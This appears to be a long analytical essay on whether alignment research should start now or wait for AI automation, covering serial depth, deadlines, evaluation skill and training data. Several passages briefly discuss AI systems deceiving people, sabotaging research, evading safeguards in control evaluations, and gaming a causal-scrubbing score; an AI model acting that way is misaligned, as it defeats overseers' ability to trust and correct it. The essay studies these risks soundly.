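OpenAI's data suggest that its agents still need substantial human help. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. A person who has to step in at an unpredictable time can't leave for the day, although she can supervise several agents at once. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show how much labour the agents save.

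Automatically scored tests largely leave out this labour. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, internal data from OpenAI and Google show that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark results suggest. The length of real research task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than in the projections he examined. He blames benchmarks for selecting tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong. Anthropic had not released equally detailed data, so he could hardly include it, and his criticism does not directly contradict METR's findings about Anthropic. But it is a reason to doubt that r falls as quickly as test scores rise, and alignment projects contain plenty of work that no machine can mark.

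Computing power can become the next constraint. When experiments take an hour to program instead of a week, researchers will want to run many more of them. Testing detectors on 20 models of similar size instead of 5 needs about four times as much computing, and faster programming doesn't shorten a three-day training run. METR saw no evidence that shortages of computing power or data would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, although it was not confident of this. But for an academic group with a fixed allowance on a shared cluster, the price of computing may determine when a large study becomes affordable.

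A team can respond to either constraint by designing fewer and better experiments. That takes judgement, which is no easier to exercise when code is easier to write.

### Execution and formalisation

The main uncertainty about the first premise is whether AI will soon speed up that part as well. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that execution is becoming cheap but not formalisation, which is turning a vague concern into a precise, answerable question. He names five properties that determine how fast AI takes over a task: how easily people can check the result, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists for such tasks, and how many fields the task combines.

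Execution does well on most of these. His examples include running a set of tests on a new model and coding a safety protocol from a specification. In March 2026 he expected AI to do almost all such work within 6 to 12 months. The success rates OpenAI estimated for its agents in October fell well short of that, though his 12 months don't end until March 2027.

More open-ended technical work is harder to predict. Africa cites Google DeepMind's research on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. He writes that the research progressed slowly even though the teams were very strong and had access to automation. They ran into problems that were hard to anticipate, such as juries whose members' verdicts were too closely correlated. Faster coding helps a team fix such problems only after someone has noticed them.

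Formalisation does badly on the same properties. A test for deception, for example, needs a definition precise enough for researchers to be confident that the test detects deception and not something else. An AI assistant can propose twenty definitions in a minute, but a person still has to decide which of them captures the original concern, with no known correct answer to check against. Africa thinks most of the research agendas he considers are stuck at this point, and says that three of the five state explicitly that they have not found the right precise questions. He expects AI to make such work perhaps twice as fast, and expects no larger change within 18 months.

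The definitions in the interpretability study are this kind of problem, but even Africa's modest figure would save a lot of time on them. If the 4.8 months of conceptual work took half as long, and implementation a quarter as long, the study would take 2.4 + 1.8 = 4.2 researcher-months, instead of the 6.6 it would take if only implementation were faster. The whole study could therefore take much less time even if, as he believes, people must continue to make the important judgements.

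The evidence for his view is weak, as he partly admits. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation "thin" and asks readers to tell him of any good benchmark for it. For the highest level of judgement, such as deciding which research directions are worth pursuing, he relies mostly on the fact that people have not claimed AI can do it. But AI companies find it easiest to publish figures on tasks they can score, so their silence about other tasks may partly reflect how hard those are to measure.

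He also reports a more radical disagreement. Some of the optimists he draws on thought that high-level judgements about safety may be unnecessary, rather than that AI will soon make them. On Africa's account, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith believes that people could check the case for a system's safety reasonably well through several independent lines of evidence. If so, more of the field's work would consist of producing and weighing such evidence, and a larger share of it would take much less effort with AI assistants.

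Africa lists several developments that would change his mind. One is a tool that quickly derives testable predictions from a proposed definition, so that researchers could reject bad definitions by experiment instead of by argument. Another is that AI trained to reason in fields with clear answers might also reason better in other fields. What researchers call taste could then turn out to be a search that a machine can do.

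A direct test of Africa's claim would give agents only a vague concern, such as that a model sometimes contradicts what it has stored, and leave them to choose one definition and defend it. Experts who did not know which definitions came from people would then look for cases that each definition classifies wrongly. If the agents' choices repeatedly held up as well as those of experienced researchers, AI could do much of the formalisation, and the 1 − f in the formula would begin to shrink too. If the agents produced good definitions but could not tell them from the bad ones, he would be right about what work will remain for people.

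## Work that has to be done early

The second premise of the case for waiting is that a result loses little by coming late. This premise can be false because somebody needs the result by a certain date, or because the work takes years however many people and AI agents join in. Either reason can apply without the other, though people often confuse them. For example, a fix for a security flaw may be urgent but take only an afternoon, while a theory of how minds form goals may take ten years even if nobody will use it before 2040.

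Better tools let a team start later and still meet a deadline, but only by as much time as the tools save. Suppose a study is due at the end of 2028 and takes six months with today's tools, so the team has to start in July. If four of those months are a public consultation that better tools can't shorten, the team could delay the start only until September, even if the rest of the work became instant.

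### Results that somebody is waiting for

Paleka listed five kinds of work that can pass his test of a clear reason to start now:

- security research that loses value with delay;
- work that unblocks the researcher or others on a problem they were going to tackle anyway;
- projects that teach important skills which won't soon become obsolete;
- evidence about current AI systems that can influence technical or policy debates already under way;
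- demonstrations of a new research agenda, which are meant to get many people thinking about a problem and needn't solve it.

Only some of this work has a deadline. A security flaw has to be fixed before an attacker finds it, and nobody knows when that will be, so sooner is better. Evidence for a policy debate has to be ready before the decision is made. Paleka's example of such evidence is research on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it. Convincing examples could help companies and governments agree on what to do.

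It is less clear whether work that other projects depend on has to be done early. If three teams can't start until somebody builds a dataset, each month of delay holds up three projects. But if those projects could wait for better tools, the dataset can wait too.

According to Paleka, the last two items make sense only if the work can change what other researchers do before AI advances much further, because ideas take time to spread. A researcher with no reputation in the area and no plan for reaching the right audience may be better off not doing it. Paleka thinks technical work has a similar problem, because insights from people outside the leading AI companies may never make it into the most advanced models.

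One reader went further and commented that no research is likely to matter unless it leads someone with power to make a better decision. That seems too strict, since a method can pass through several research teams before a company adopts it. Still, a researcher who says her project can't wait should be able to explain who will use the result and what they will do differently.

### Making early AI researchers safe to use

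The AI safety researcher Erik Jenner worried that he was doing his research at the wrong time. He worked on interpretability and on detecting anomalies in a model's internal workings. Much of this work looked well suited to automation, and people might not strictly need it to safely use the first AI systems that could automate it. If both were true, he reasoned, the work should wait until AI could speed it up. He suggested two better uses of the time.

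One is to develop methods that help people use those early systems safely. His example is the control evaluations of Redwood Research, a non-profit. In a control evaluation, researchers assume that a model is trying to get around its safeguards and test whether the safeguards would stop or catch it.

A company has to find out whether it can trust automated researchers before it hands research to them. It can't leave that question to the automated researchers themselves, because it would first have to trust their answer. It can use weaker assistants that it already trusts, which reduces the effort of coding.

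Jenner also suggests work that AI will speed up little at first and that people will need in order to align later systems. Waiting saves little labour on such work, so by the earlier arithmetic about project order, it should come first. Ideally, it would also allow AI to do more. For example, he thinks it may be hard to use AI to work out what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour. Once people have settled that, they can safely have AI search for such explanations. One existing attempt at such a standard, causal scrubbing, tests an explanation by replacing the internal activity that should not matter if the explanation is right and checking whether the model still behaves the same way.

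He also sees a difficulty with developing concepts first, because researchers can hardly develop good ones without experiments. They may therefore need to run some experiments now that would take less effort later with AI. He expects these to differ in kind and amount from experiments that are a project's main product. In the interpretability study, a team that mainly wanted to compare two definitions might use one model and a few hundred questions, and leave the other models and the thousands of questions for later.

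### Presuming that later questions can wait

*Which questions can't we punt?* (Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar, February 2026) proposes postponing, or "punting", questions by default. Lizka Vaintrob is a researcher at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI. The essay is about AI strategy, which includes questions such as which dangers will come first and how AI might concentrate power, but one of its examples is the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

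The argument is that strategy has more open questions than researchers can work on, but AI will at some point increase their capacity enormously. Extra research done today could then be worth very little, unless it helps people before that point or makes AI's contribution arrive sooner or improves it. The top priority is therefore to inform the decisions that people have to make before then.

For concreteness, Vaintrob and colleagues define this early period as ending a month or two after the capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's, which gives the new capacity time to produce something. At that level, the field would do in one month what now takes it more than eight years. Their "eyeballed" guess is that the period will last about five years, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15. Counted from the essay's date, it would end around early 2031, with a range from the summer of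 2027 to 2041.

A question that needs an answer in 2029 belongs to the early period on the central guess but not on the shortest one. Vaintrob and colleagues therefore consider it useful in itself to find out when an issue will arise. They also point out that nobody knows in what order AI will acquire its abilities. If it becomes good at strategic research relatively late, a great deal may happen before it can help.

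For issues that belong to later stages, they reverse the usual burden of proof. A researcher should assume that a question can wait unless she has a specific reason to work on it now. Showing that a field is important and that few people work on it isn't enough. But they would often still do a little quick analysis on a question they put off, to get a first answer and in case they were wrong that it could wait.

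Under this rule, researchers would postpone much of the work on scenarios where superintelligence arrives in a world otherwise like today's, along with plans for dealing with agents whose intelligence approaches some theoretical limit. Vaintrob and colleagues would not postpone research on the risks from misaligned AI in the early period and shortly afterwards, or attempts to build systems safe and robust enough to trust with harder problems later. They would also continue work on better concepts for alignment and on the pressures that determine which kinds of AI systems people build and deploy.

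Their reason for continuing to work on concepts resembles Jenner's. AI may learn to do research within an existing set of concepts before it can devise good new ones. If so, human work on concepts will stay useful for longer and will help people use large amounts of AI labour in the meantime.

Proponents of postponing work on strong superintelligence allow that working on it directly could be reasonable on some views of the future. Their argument assumes some continuity, with small transformations tending to come before big ones. Somebody who expects one sudden jump can't count on an early period in which to catch up. The argument also assumes that the AI labour will come in time, and readers disputed in the comments how likely that is.

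Another reader pointed out that strategy is about as purely intellectual as work can be, whereas other preparations have built-in delays. The reader's main example was monitoring and defence against biological threats. Building a coalition also takes time. The presumption in favour of postponing is therefore stronger for an essay on superintelligence than for a project that requires new equipment or the consent of several governments.

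### How the date changes the value of work

Ord (2014) considered the same problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, when the dates seemed much further off. He described five ways in which the value of an hour's work on existential risks (those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) depends on when somebody does it.

One reason to work later is that people understand a distant threat less well than a close one, so early work is more likely to address the wrong problem. A researcher who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that another risk was worse, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

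Course setting is a reason to work early. If a movement is training the wrong specialists, it gains more from finding out this year than in ten years. Self-improvement is another reason, because a person who learns a skill sooner has longer to use it. Growth is a third, because work now produces more resources later. Ord thought that an hour spent early on attracting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

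The last factor is serial depth, the number of stages that must be done in order. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research may be similar, with many stages that each depend on the one before. This favours an early start, but Ord was less certain of this factor than of any other on his list. The examples he knew from business seemed to involve a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how many years ahead the research had to begin.

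He concluded that people should concentrate for the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and do more of the research on specific risks in the decades after that. Research on specific risks done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools. He made exceptions for early research that served one of those first three aims by showing whether a risk was real, earning academic respect for the subject or helping to raise money.

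His decade ended in 2024, and the period ahead now looks much shorter than it did to him. In a survey he cited, the median expert expected a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading researchers was 2050. With five years left instead of thirty, a movement has far less time to grow. At 20% a year, it would be about 240 times as large after thirty years, if nothing slowed it down, but only 2.5 times as large after five.

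Nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing in advance which work will be useful, is less of a problem for some alignment research now that people can experiment on systems that behave in worrying ways. It remains serious for plans about superintelligence, which nobody has built. Serial depth, the number of stages that must be done in order, matters more now. A two-year sequence of stages was no reason to hurry when thirty years were available, but it takes up 40% of a five-year period.

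### Research that more workers cannot shorten

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives serial depth much more weight than Ord did. In *A note about differential technological development*, he answered people who justify making AI more capable by saying that their research helps alignment even more. He objected that such work uses up time that alignment research needs, and illustrated this with a simple model.

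In the model, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, a development that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also gets all 900 person-years of parallel work done, because the field would have only 24 years for the 25-year pieces.

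As a rule of thumb, Soares considers research more parallel the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, because many people can make observations at the same time, and more serial the more it depends on a good theory or the right concepts. He reads the history of mathematics and physics as showing that a field often builds on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will hardly be enough, no matter how many people work on it.

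Soares used this model to argue against shortening the time available. He invented the numbers, and he says his real view is more complicated. If people have only five years, they will not finish a piece of work that takes 25, whether they start today or in 2028. A long sequence of steps is therefore a reason to start now only if the team can still finish in time, which in this example would require extending the five years, or if a half-finished theory is useful.

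Readers of his post disagreed about how much alignment work is serial. One noted that his examples all come from mathematics or theory, and that engineering is far more parallel, as rapid technical progress during wars suggests. The reply was that alignment was not yet a well-specified engineering problem. Once somebody works out how to approach it, many engineers can probably help at the same time.

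Both could be right about different parts of the field. Ten teams can test ten models or try out ten definitions in parallel, but they can't test a definition that nobody has proposed. The first reader added that people may need the results of parallel research to find out which work is serial. Quick experiments can reveal which theoretical question is holding up everything else.

### Leaving safety to the last moment

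If extra labour and better information both arrive late, alignment researchers might plan a sprint at the end. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the term "endgame safety" for safety work that people leave until just before, or even after, somebody is running AI that could permanently escape human control. Some of this work is unavoidable, because nobody can check such a system's source code for bugs before the code exists.

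Byrnes disputes the view that these late researchers will be better placed and that today's resources should therefore go to them. Although they will know more about how AGI works and may have early versions to test, he expects them to be under severe time pressure, because a developer that delays its system may see someone less careful release one first.

He then lists things that take time however many people help. Conceptual research may take years. The ideas then have to spread, and counterintuitive ones can take years more while people refine the arguments, gather evidence and find ways to teach them. He compares this with the slow acceptance of evolution and plate tectonics, where some opponents never changed their minds. If safety requires complex tools, somebody has to design, build and debug them. An organisation that hires very quickly also has to take people who know less and need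 training, so teaching people about the subject now makes later expansion easier.

Knowledge may also come too late to use. A researcher could watch an early system deceive people and still not know how to stop it. She might apply a patch that only makes the deception harder to catch, or find that the whole approach is wrong when nobody has time to start again. Byrnes argues that early hints about safety can influence which kind of AI people develop, but once one approach is nearly finished, a different one will struggle to catch up.

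AI assistants weaken some of the reasons to start early. A team that needs a complicated testing tool in 2029 may be able to build it in days, without rushing to hire programmers. But assistants don't relieve the pressure from competitors, who have the same ones. It is also unclear whether they will help a regulator understand an unfamiliar argument much sooner.

Byrnes still agrees that some safety work should be done now and some at the end, and that people should plan for both. He objects to treating the end as simply a better time to work, because people will have more information then but less time.

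### When AI also thinks faster

Soares and Byrnes are both talking about adding people. AI labour could also differ from extra people by getting through a sequence of steps faster. A language model can write a page of argument in less than a minute, criticise it and start again, without needing rest. If it can do the intellectual part of each step well, a line of reasoning that takes a person a year might take it a few weeks.

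A reader of *A note about differential technological development* suggested that methods good enough to align AI of about human ability might be enough for now, because people could use that AI to help align its successors. This works only if alignment methods stay ahead of what AI can do, which the reader thought would probably require an agreement not to build systems more powerful than people know how to align. If the plan is sound, the most urgent work is the kind Jenner put first, developing methods for safely using early AI systems as researchers.

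A little arithmetic shows how much difference faster thinking makes. Suppose a sequence of steps would take people six years, somebody needs the result in five, and AI starts to make each step k times as fast three years from now. A team that starts s years from now completes 3 − s years' worth of steps before the AI arrives and 2k years' worth in the two years after. It finishes in time if these add up to at least six, so the latest it can start is

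s = 2k − 3.

| Speed of each step once AI helps | Latest start |
|---|---|
| No faster | A year ago |
| 1.5 times as fast | Now |
| 2 times as fast | In 1 year |
| 3 times as fast | In 3 years |

Africa guessed that AI would make formalisation perhaps twice as fast. At that rate the team could wait a year, and each year of work done now would save only six months of work later. But if the AI arrived a year later than expected, the team would have to start now, so a modest speed-up leaves little room for error in the forecast. If AI made the steps three times as fast, the team could leave all the work until it arrived.

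Faster thinking doesn't shorten steps that consist of waiting. The hardware still limits how quickly a training run finishes. Researchers have to wait six months to learn how people behave after six months with a new system. A parliament meets on its own timetable, and new inspectors need practice before anyone can rely on them.

Human judgement can also limit how much AI speeds up a sequence of steps. If each step takes four weeks, and a person spends one of them checking the result before the next step can start, AI that did the rest instantly would make the sequence at most four times as fast. A team could check less often, but then it might build five more steps on a mistake in the first.

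### A benchmark, a definition and a standard

A jailbreak benchmark is a set of prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training, plus a program that scores whether they succeed. Most of the work is implementation, and little of it has to be done in sequence, since a hundred agents can write and test prompts at the same time. It therefore seems at first like an ideal project to postpone.

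But people may learn little about the models of 2029 from attacks that work on those of 2027, just as Paleka's competition paper was soon out of date. A team that postpones a test of the 2027 models is therefore skipping it and will have to build a different one later. So the decision depends on whether anybody will use the benchmark in 2027. If a company has agreed to withhold a model that fails it, the team has a deadline and should build the benchmark now, with as little work as possible. If the benchmark would only produce another ranking of models, the team should skip it. If the team finds a serious new attack while building the benchmark, it should report the attack immediately rather than wait until the benchmark is finished.

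Researchers need to define honest behaviour before automated studies of honesty begin, although usually nobody outside the field is waiting for the definition on a given day. They have to decide, for example, whether a model is honest when it gives a true answer that it can expect to mislead, or when it repeats a falsehood absorbed from its training data. The interpretability study depends on such a definition, and so will any large set of automated studies. If agents run fifty of them on a poor definition, people will have to discard or reinterpret many of the results.

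The work is also partly serial. Somebody proposes a definition, others find counterexamples, and the next proposal has to deal with those. Six rounds of two months each would take a year. Several teams can work on rival definitions, which raises the chance that one succeeds, but each team still has to go through its own rounds. AI assistants can shorten a round by producing counterexamples in minutes. If each round then takes one month, the six rounds would take six months.

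That makes waiting less harmful than Soares's model would suggest. But researchers should not leave the definition until last, because the coding depends on it. They should start now with small experiments and focus on systems that people can already test. Work on a definition meant to hold for superintelligence is subject to nearsightedness, and most of it can wait under the presumption of Vaintrob and colleagues.

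The strongest case for starting early is a safety standard that needs broad agreement. Suppose governments and AI companies want a common rule on what evidence a company must provide before it lets AI agents run experiments without supervision. The rule has to be in force before companies give agents that freedom, so it has a deadline, though nobody knows exactly when. The work also has to be done in stages, one after another. If drafting takes three months, consultation six, revision three, formal adoption six and training inspectors six, the whole process takes two years.

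If AI assistants reduced the drafting and revision time to nothing, the process would still take 18 months. The latest start for a standard that has to apply from January 2030 would move by only six months, from January 2028 to July 2028. Given Byrnes's point about the spread of ideas, even this timetable is optimistic, because it allows no time for participants to accept that they need a rule.

Starting early risks writing the wrong test into the standard, since a threshold that suits the agents of 2026 may fail for those of 2030. A group can reduce this risk by starting now to work out who has to agree, who will inspect, and how they will revise the rule, while leaving the exact tests and thresholds until shortly before adoption. The tests are mostly implementation, so AI will also save the most effort there. Vaintrob and colleagues similarly recommend asking, for issues that can otherwise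 wait, whether people will later regret not having built a coalition and how long building one would take.

Paleka's condition still applies to anyone who does this work. A researcher whom no government or company consults could spend two years on a standard that nobody adopts. She might contribute more by supplying evidence to a group that is already negotiating a standard, and the group's timetable would then set her deadline.

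## What early human work gives to automated researchers

The third premise of the case for waiting is that early work produces nothing that later work needs. People who reject it point to three by-products: the ability to judge research, data for training and testing AI systems, and definitions or plans for those systems to work from. Any of these could justify starting early, but only if early work is needed to produce it and people could not get it later with much less effort.

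### Why some research is easy to check

Developers can automate a kind of work much more easily if they can tell when it is done well. They can then reward a model for good work during training, or try different setups and keep the ones that succeed. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith therefore sorts research by how people check it.

Some research aims to improve a measurable result. For example, a developer who wants a model to predict text better can measure its errors before and after a change. Alignment research also has measurable targets, such as reducing how often a model cheats on tests.

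Ordinary empirical science takes more judgement. People have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits everything else they know. Carlsmith still thinks people have a fairly good record of judging such work, because experiments and mathematical proofs expose many wrong ideas.

Carlsmith calls research conceptual only if no experiment or proof can test it by the time people have to judge it, so they can only think and argue about it. His examples include philosophy and predictions about the far future, where disagreements last much longer. Einstein's relativity took great conceptual insight, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions.

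The interpretability study contains work of each kind. The team can measure a detector's accuracy as a number. They can also reword the questions to test whether the detector responds to a conflict with stored information or just to odd wording. But no experiment can settle what should count as stored information.

Carlsmith proposes automating the research that people can check by experiment, then using a great deal of that automated research to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce those results with the system's help. Because the researchers already know the results, they could measure which kinds of AI help lead non-specialists to them. They could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and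 test whether AI assistance helps those people notice the mistakes.

Researchers could also study the AI system itself by training it on easy problems and testing whether its good behaviour carries over to harder ones that people can still check. The results would be some evidence of how it behaves on problems too hard for anyone to check.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this can produce AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is right, researchers have some reason to wait. A researcher who spends 2027 learning to recognise bad detectors may find that an AI reviewer does it better in 2029.

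Somebody has to judge the first automated experiments before those experiments can improve anyone's judgement. Carlsmith notes that people already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. He also considers the possibility that AI systems will deliberately sabotage the research they produce. The good record of ordinary science is less reassuring about sabotage, because scientists have seldom had to check for it.

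A reader of the essay pointed out another difficulty with AI reviewers. A person can usually confirm an AI's report that a paper is missing something, but can't easily confirm a report that nothing is missing.

### Hiring for work one can do

In an online discussion of which research questions can wait, a commenter compared automating research with hiring. It is easier for employers to hire for a job they know how to do well, because they know what to ask candidates and which mistakes matter. Doing some of the research may similarly teach people what good work looks like and how to automate it.

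Employers also hire people, such as accountants, for jobs they can't do themselves, and rely on qualifications and references. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes judging a piece of work directly from judging the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a physics textbook may trust it because of its authors' reputation. A researcher often has good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work. She may not have such evidence about an AI system, so she has to rely more on judging the work itself.

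A hypothetical example shows how much this ability could help. Suppose agents deliver fifty detector studies, of which ten are sound. A reviewer who accepts 90% of the sound studies and 30% of the unsound ones ends up with 21 studies, of which 9 are sound. If hands-on experience lets her cut the 30% to 10%, she ends up with 13, including the same 9 sound ones.

If the agents improve until 40 of the 50 studies are sound, the less experienced reviewer accepts 39, of which 36 are sound, so more experience can add little. The ability to evaluate research is most valuable while agents produce a lot of it and much of it is bad. It would stay valuable for longer if the remaining flaws were serious, or if an AI system had hidden them on purpose.

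### Two papers that agents wrote

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents handle a whole research question. They gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as conference submissions. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables.

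The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but the agents did all the research engineering.

The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small tests, mostly on hand-picked or artificial data. In the study of tables, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no usable signal existed inside the model, which the grader called "a huge leap".

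AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewing system did not accept a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. But the human graders could tell which faults ruined the papers, while the AI reviews mixed those faults with many minor ones. The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

The experiment can't show whether the graders' months of hands-on work explain this, because nobody without that experience graded the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues also describe both papers as unambiguously poor, so a newcomer might have rejected them too. To test the value of experience, researchers could have two groups grade a mix of good and bad agent-written papers, one group that had worked on such questions and one that had only read about them.

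Two cases show that agents can do all the engineering and still produce bad research. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, since an agent that succeeds half the time would fail both attempts a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected the design and their interpretation of the results.

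They repeated the study of tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, so the problem isn't confined to one model. They plan to test newer models on more papers. If those models can recognise an inadequate experiment and start again, people will need less of the evaluation skill these graders had.

### Learning while an assistant writes the code

Starting the interpretability study now improves a researcher's judgement only if she learns from it. AI assistants would do much of the work, and people can finish a task with an assistant without learning much.

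In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without AI, 26 in each group. All used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. The AI group had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to either task. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

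The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a slightly larger gap.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check code written by AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them itself.

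They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
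| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations might have scored well anyway. The quiz came straight after the tasks and measured knowledge of one library, which is very different from the ability to judge research. GPT-4o is also an old model. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people would learn even less with coding agents, which people can use without thinking much about what to ask.

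*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves people's immediate performance but leaves their later unaided performance unchanged or worse. The result depends a lot on how people interact with the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles first without AI, then with AI help available on request, and then without it again. Those who used AI in place of their own reasoning tended to develop less skill.

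*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Its results are consistent with programmers learning less when AI replaces their practice than when AI supplements it. Nobody assigned users to either habit, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

This weakens the argument for starting the whole study early. If the researcher delegates all the coding, she gets the detectors but misses much of the learning that was supposed to justify the early start. If she writes all the code by hand, the study will probably take more than 12 months, because that estimate assumes she uses today's assistants. She can avoid both problems by doing a small part of the study by hand and asking for explanations when she uses an assistant.

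She might also learn faster by waiting. With the agents of 2029, a newcomer could perhaps run twenty small detector studies in a month. A colleague could plant flaws in some of them and tell her the same day which flaws she had missed. But the colleague would have to know which flaws are realistic, and the newcomer would have to finish practising before anyone relied on her judgement. A few experienced people could train many others, which is a reason for some researchers, but not all, to do this work early.

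### Papers, grades and logs as data

Early research also leaves records that developers could use to train automated researchers or to test them.

Developers can train a model to imitate experts' past papers, in the hope that it will approach new questions the same way. Carlsmith imagines a model that imitates a top researcher so well that people trust it even when they can't check its answers. He considers it an open question whether this could work, partly because there may be too little data from any one researcher. The researcher's published work also leaves out her thoughts.

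Developers can train an AI grader by showing a model many research proposals with experts' scores until it can predict the scores of new ones. They can then use its predictions to reward a research agent during training or to filter out the agent's weaker ideas. If the grader has learned to give long proposals higher scores, though, the agent will learn to write long proposals.

Research logs could supply what papers leave out, such as the ideas a team dropped and the results that led it to drop them. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues could have benefited from better examples of such decisions. The agent studying tables had rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline but never tried a fundamentally different approach.

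Test problems let people measure an agent's progress, though they don't teach it anything. Kirgis and colleagues needed unpublished human papers for their experiment, and they point out that new ones can be used in future tests. Each paper is useful as a test for only a short time, because agents can look up its findings once it is public. A team that is about to publish can therefore offer its research question as a test first, though grading an agent's answer properly takes days.

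There is little evidence that such records make automated researchers better. Carlsmith argues that alignment is a young field, and that its shortage of good examples and of experts to give feedback could hold automation back. But he does not measure how much more data would help. Kirgis and colleagues used human papers to test agents but did not train agents on them.

They did try to learn from agents' logs. After two pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the results and a full log and asked it to improve the agents' instructions and tools to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to address the main problems. This was one informal attempt with logs of failed research, so logs of good human research could still help more. A proper test would train two copies of a model, one on human research logs and one on the same amount of other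 scientific text, and have experts compare their work without knowing which was which.

The amount of data also matters. If an AI grader agrees with experts on 16 of 20 papers, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, which is too wide a range to tell whether to trust it. With 160 agreements out of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. A twelve-month study adds only one paper to such a collection, and training a grader may take far more examples than testing one.

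Existing grades are also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A model trained on such grades would learn partly from chance. Careful grades from people who know the question are better but take much longer, and the graders may still disagree about conceptual work.

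Most of this data can be gathered later. Experts can grade old papers in 2029, perhaps with AI help, and developers can collect published papers at any time. But a team that doesn't record why it dropped an idea may be unable to reconstruct its reasons two years later. Researchers who are working anyway should therefore keep a log, which might take ten minutes a day. It would be hard to justify starting a year-long project just to produce a log.

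### A definition that agents can use

Jenner's example of a definition that AI could work from was causal scrubbing, the replacement test for explanations of a model's behaviour.

Suppose a model completes sentences with "is" or "are". A researcher believes that one of its components passes on only whether the subject is singular or plural. To test this, she runs the model on "The keys on the table" and on "The dogs in the garden" and records the component's activity each time. She then runs the model on the first sentence again, but replaces the component's activity with what she recorded for the second.

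Both subjects are plural, so if the explanation is right, the model should still choose "are" after the replacement. She repeats this with many pairs of sentences. If the model chose correctly 95% of the time before the replacements and 94% afterwards, the explanation has held up well. If the rate falls to 70%, the component was also passing on something else the model needs. The full method makes many such replacements throughout the model.

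Once researchers accept this test, an agent can propose a thousand explanations overnight and score each one. In Carlsmith's terms, the researchers have turned part of a conceptual question into a number to improve.

Researchers still have to watch for explanations that score well without explaining anything. If an explanation treats every detail of the model's activity as important, the test can't replace anything, so the model behaves exactly as before and the explanation gets a perfect score. An agent optimizing only for the score might settle on such an explanation. So researchers also have to require simple explanations and decide what counts as simple.

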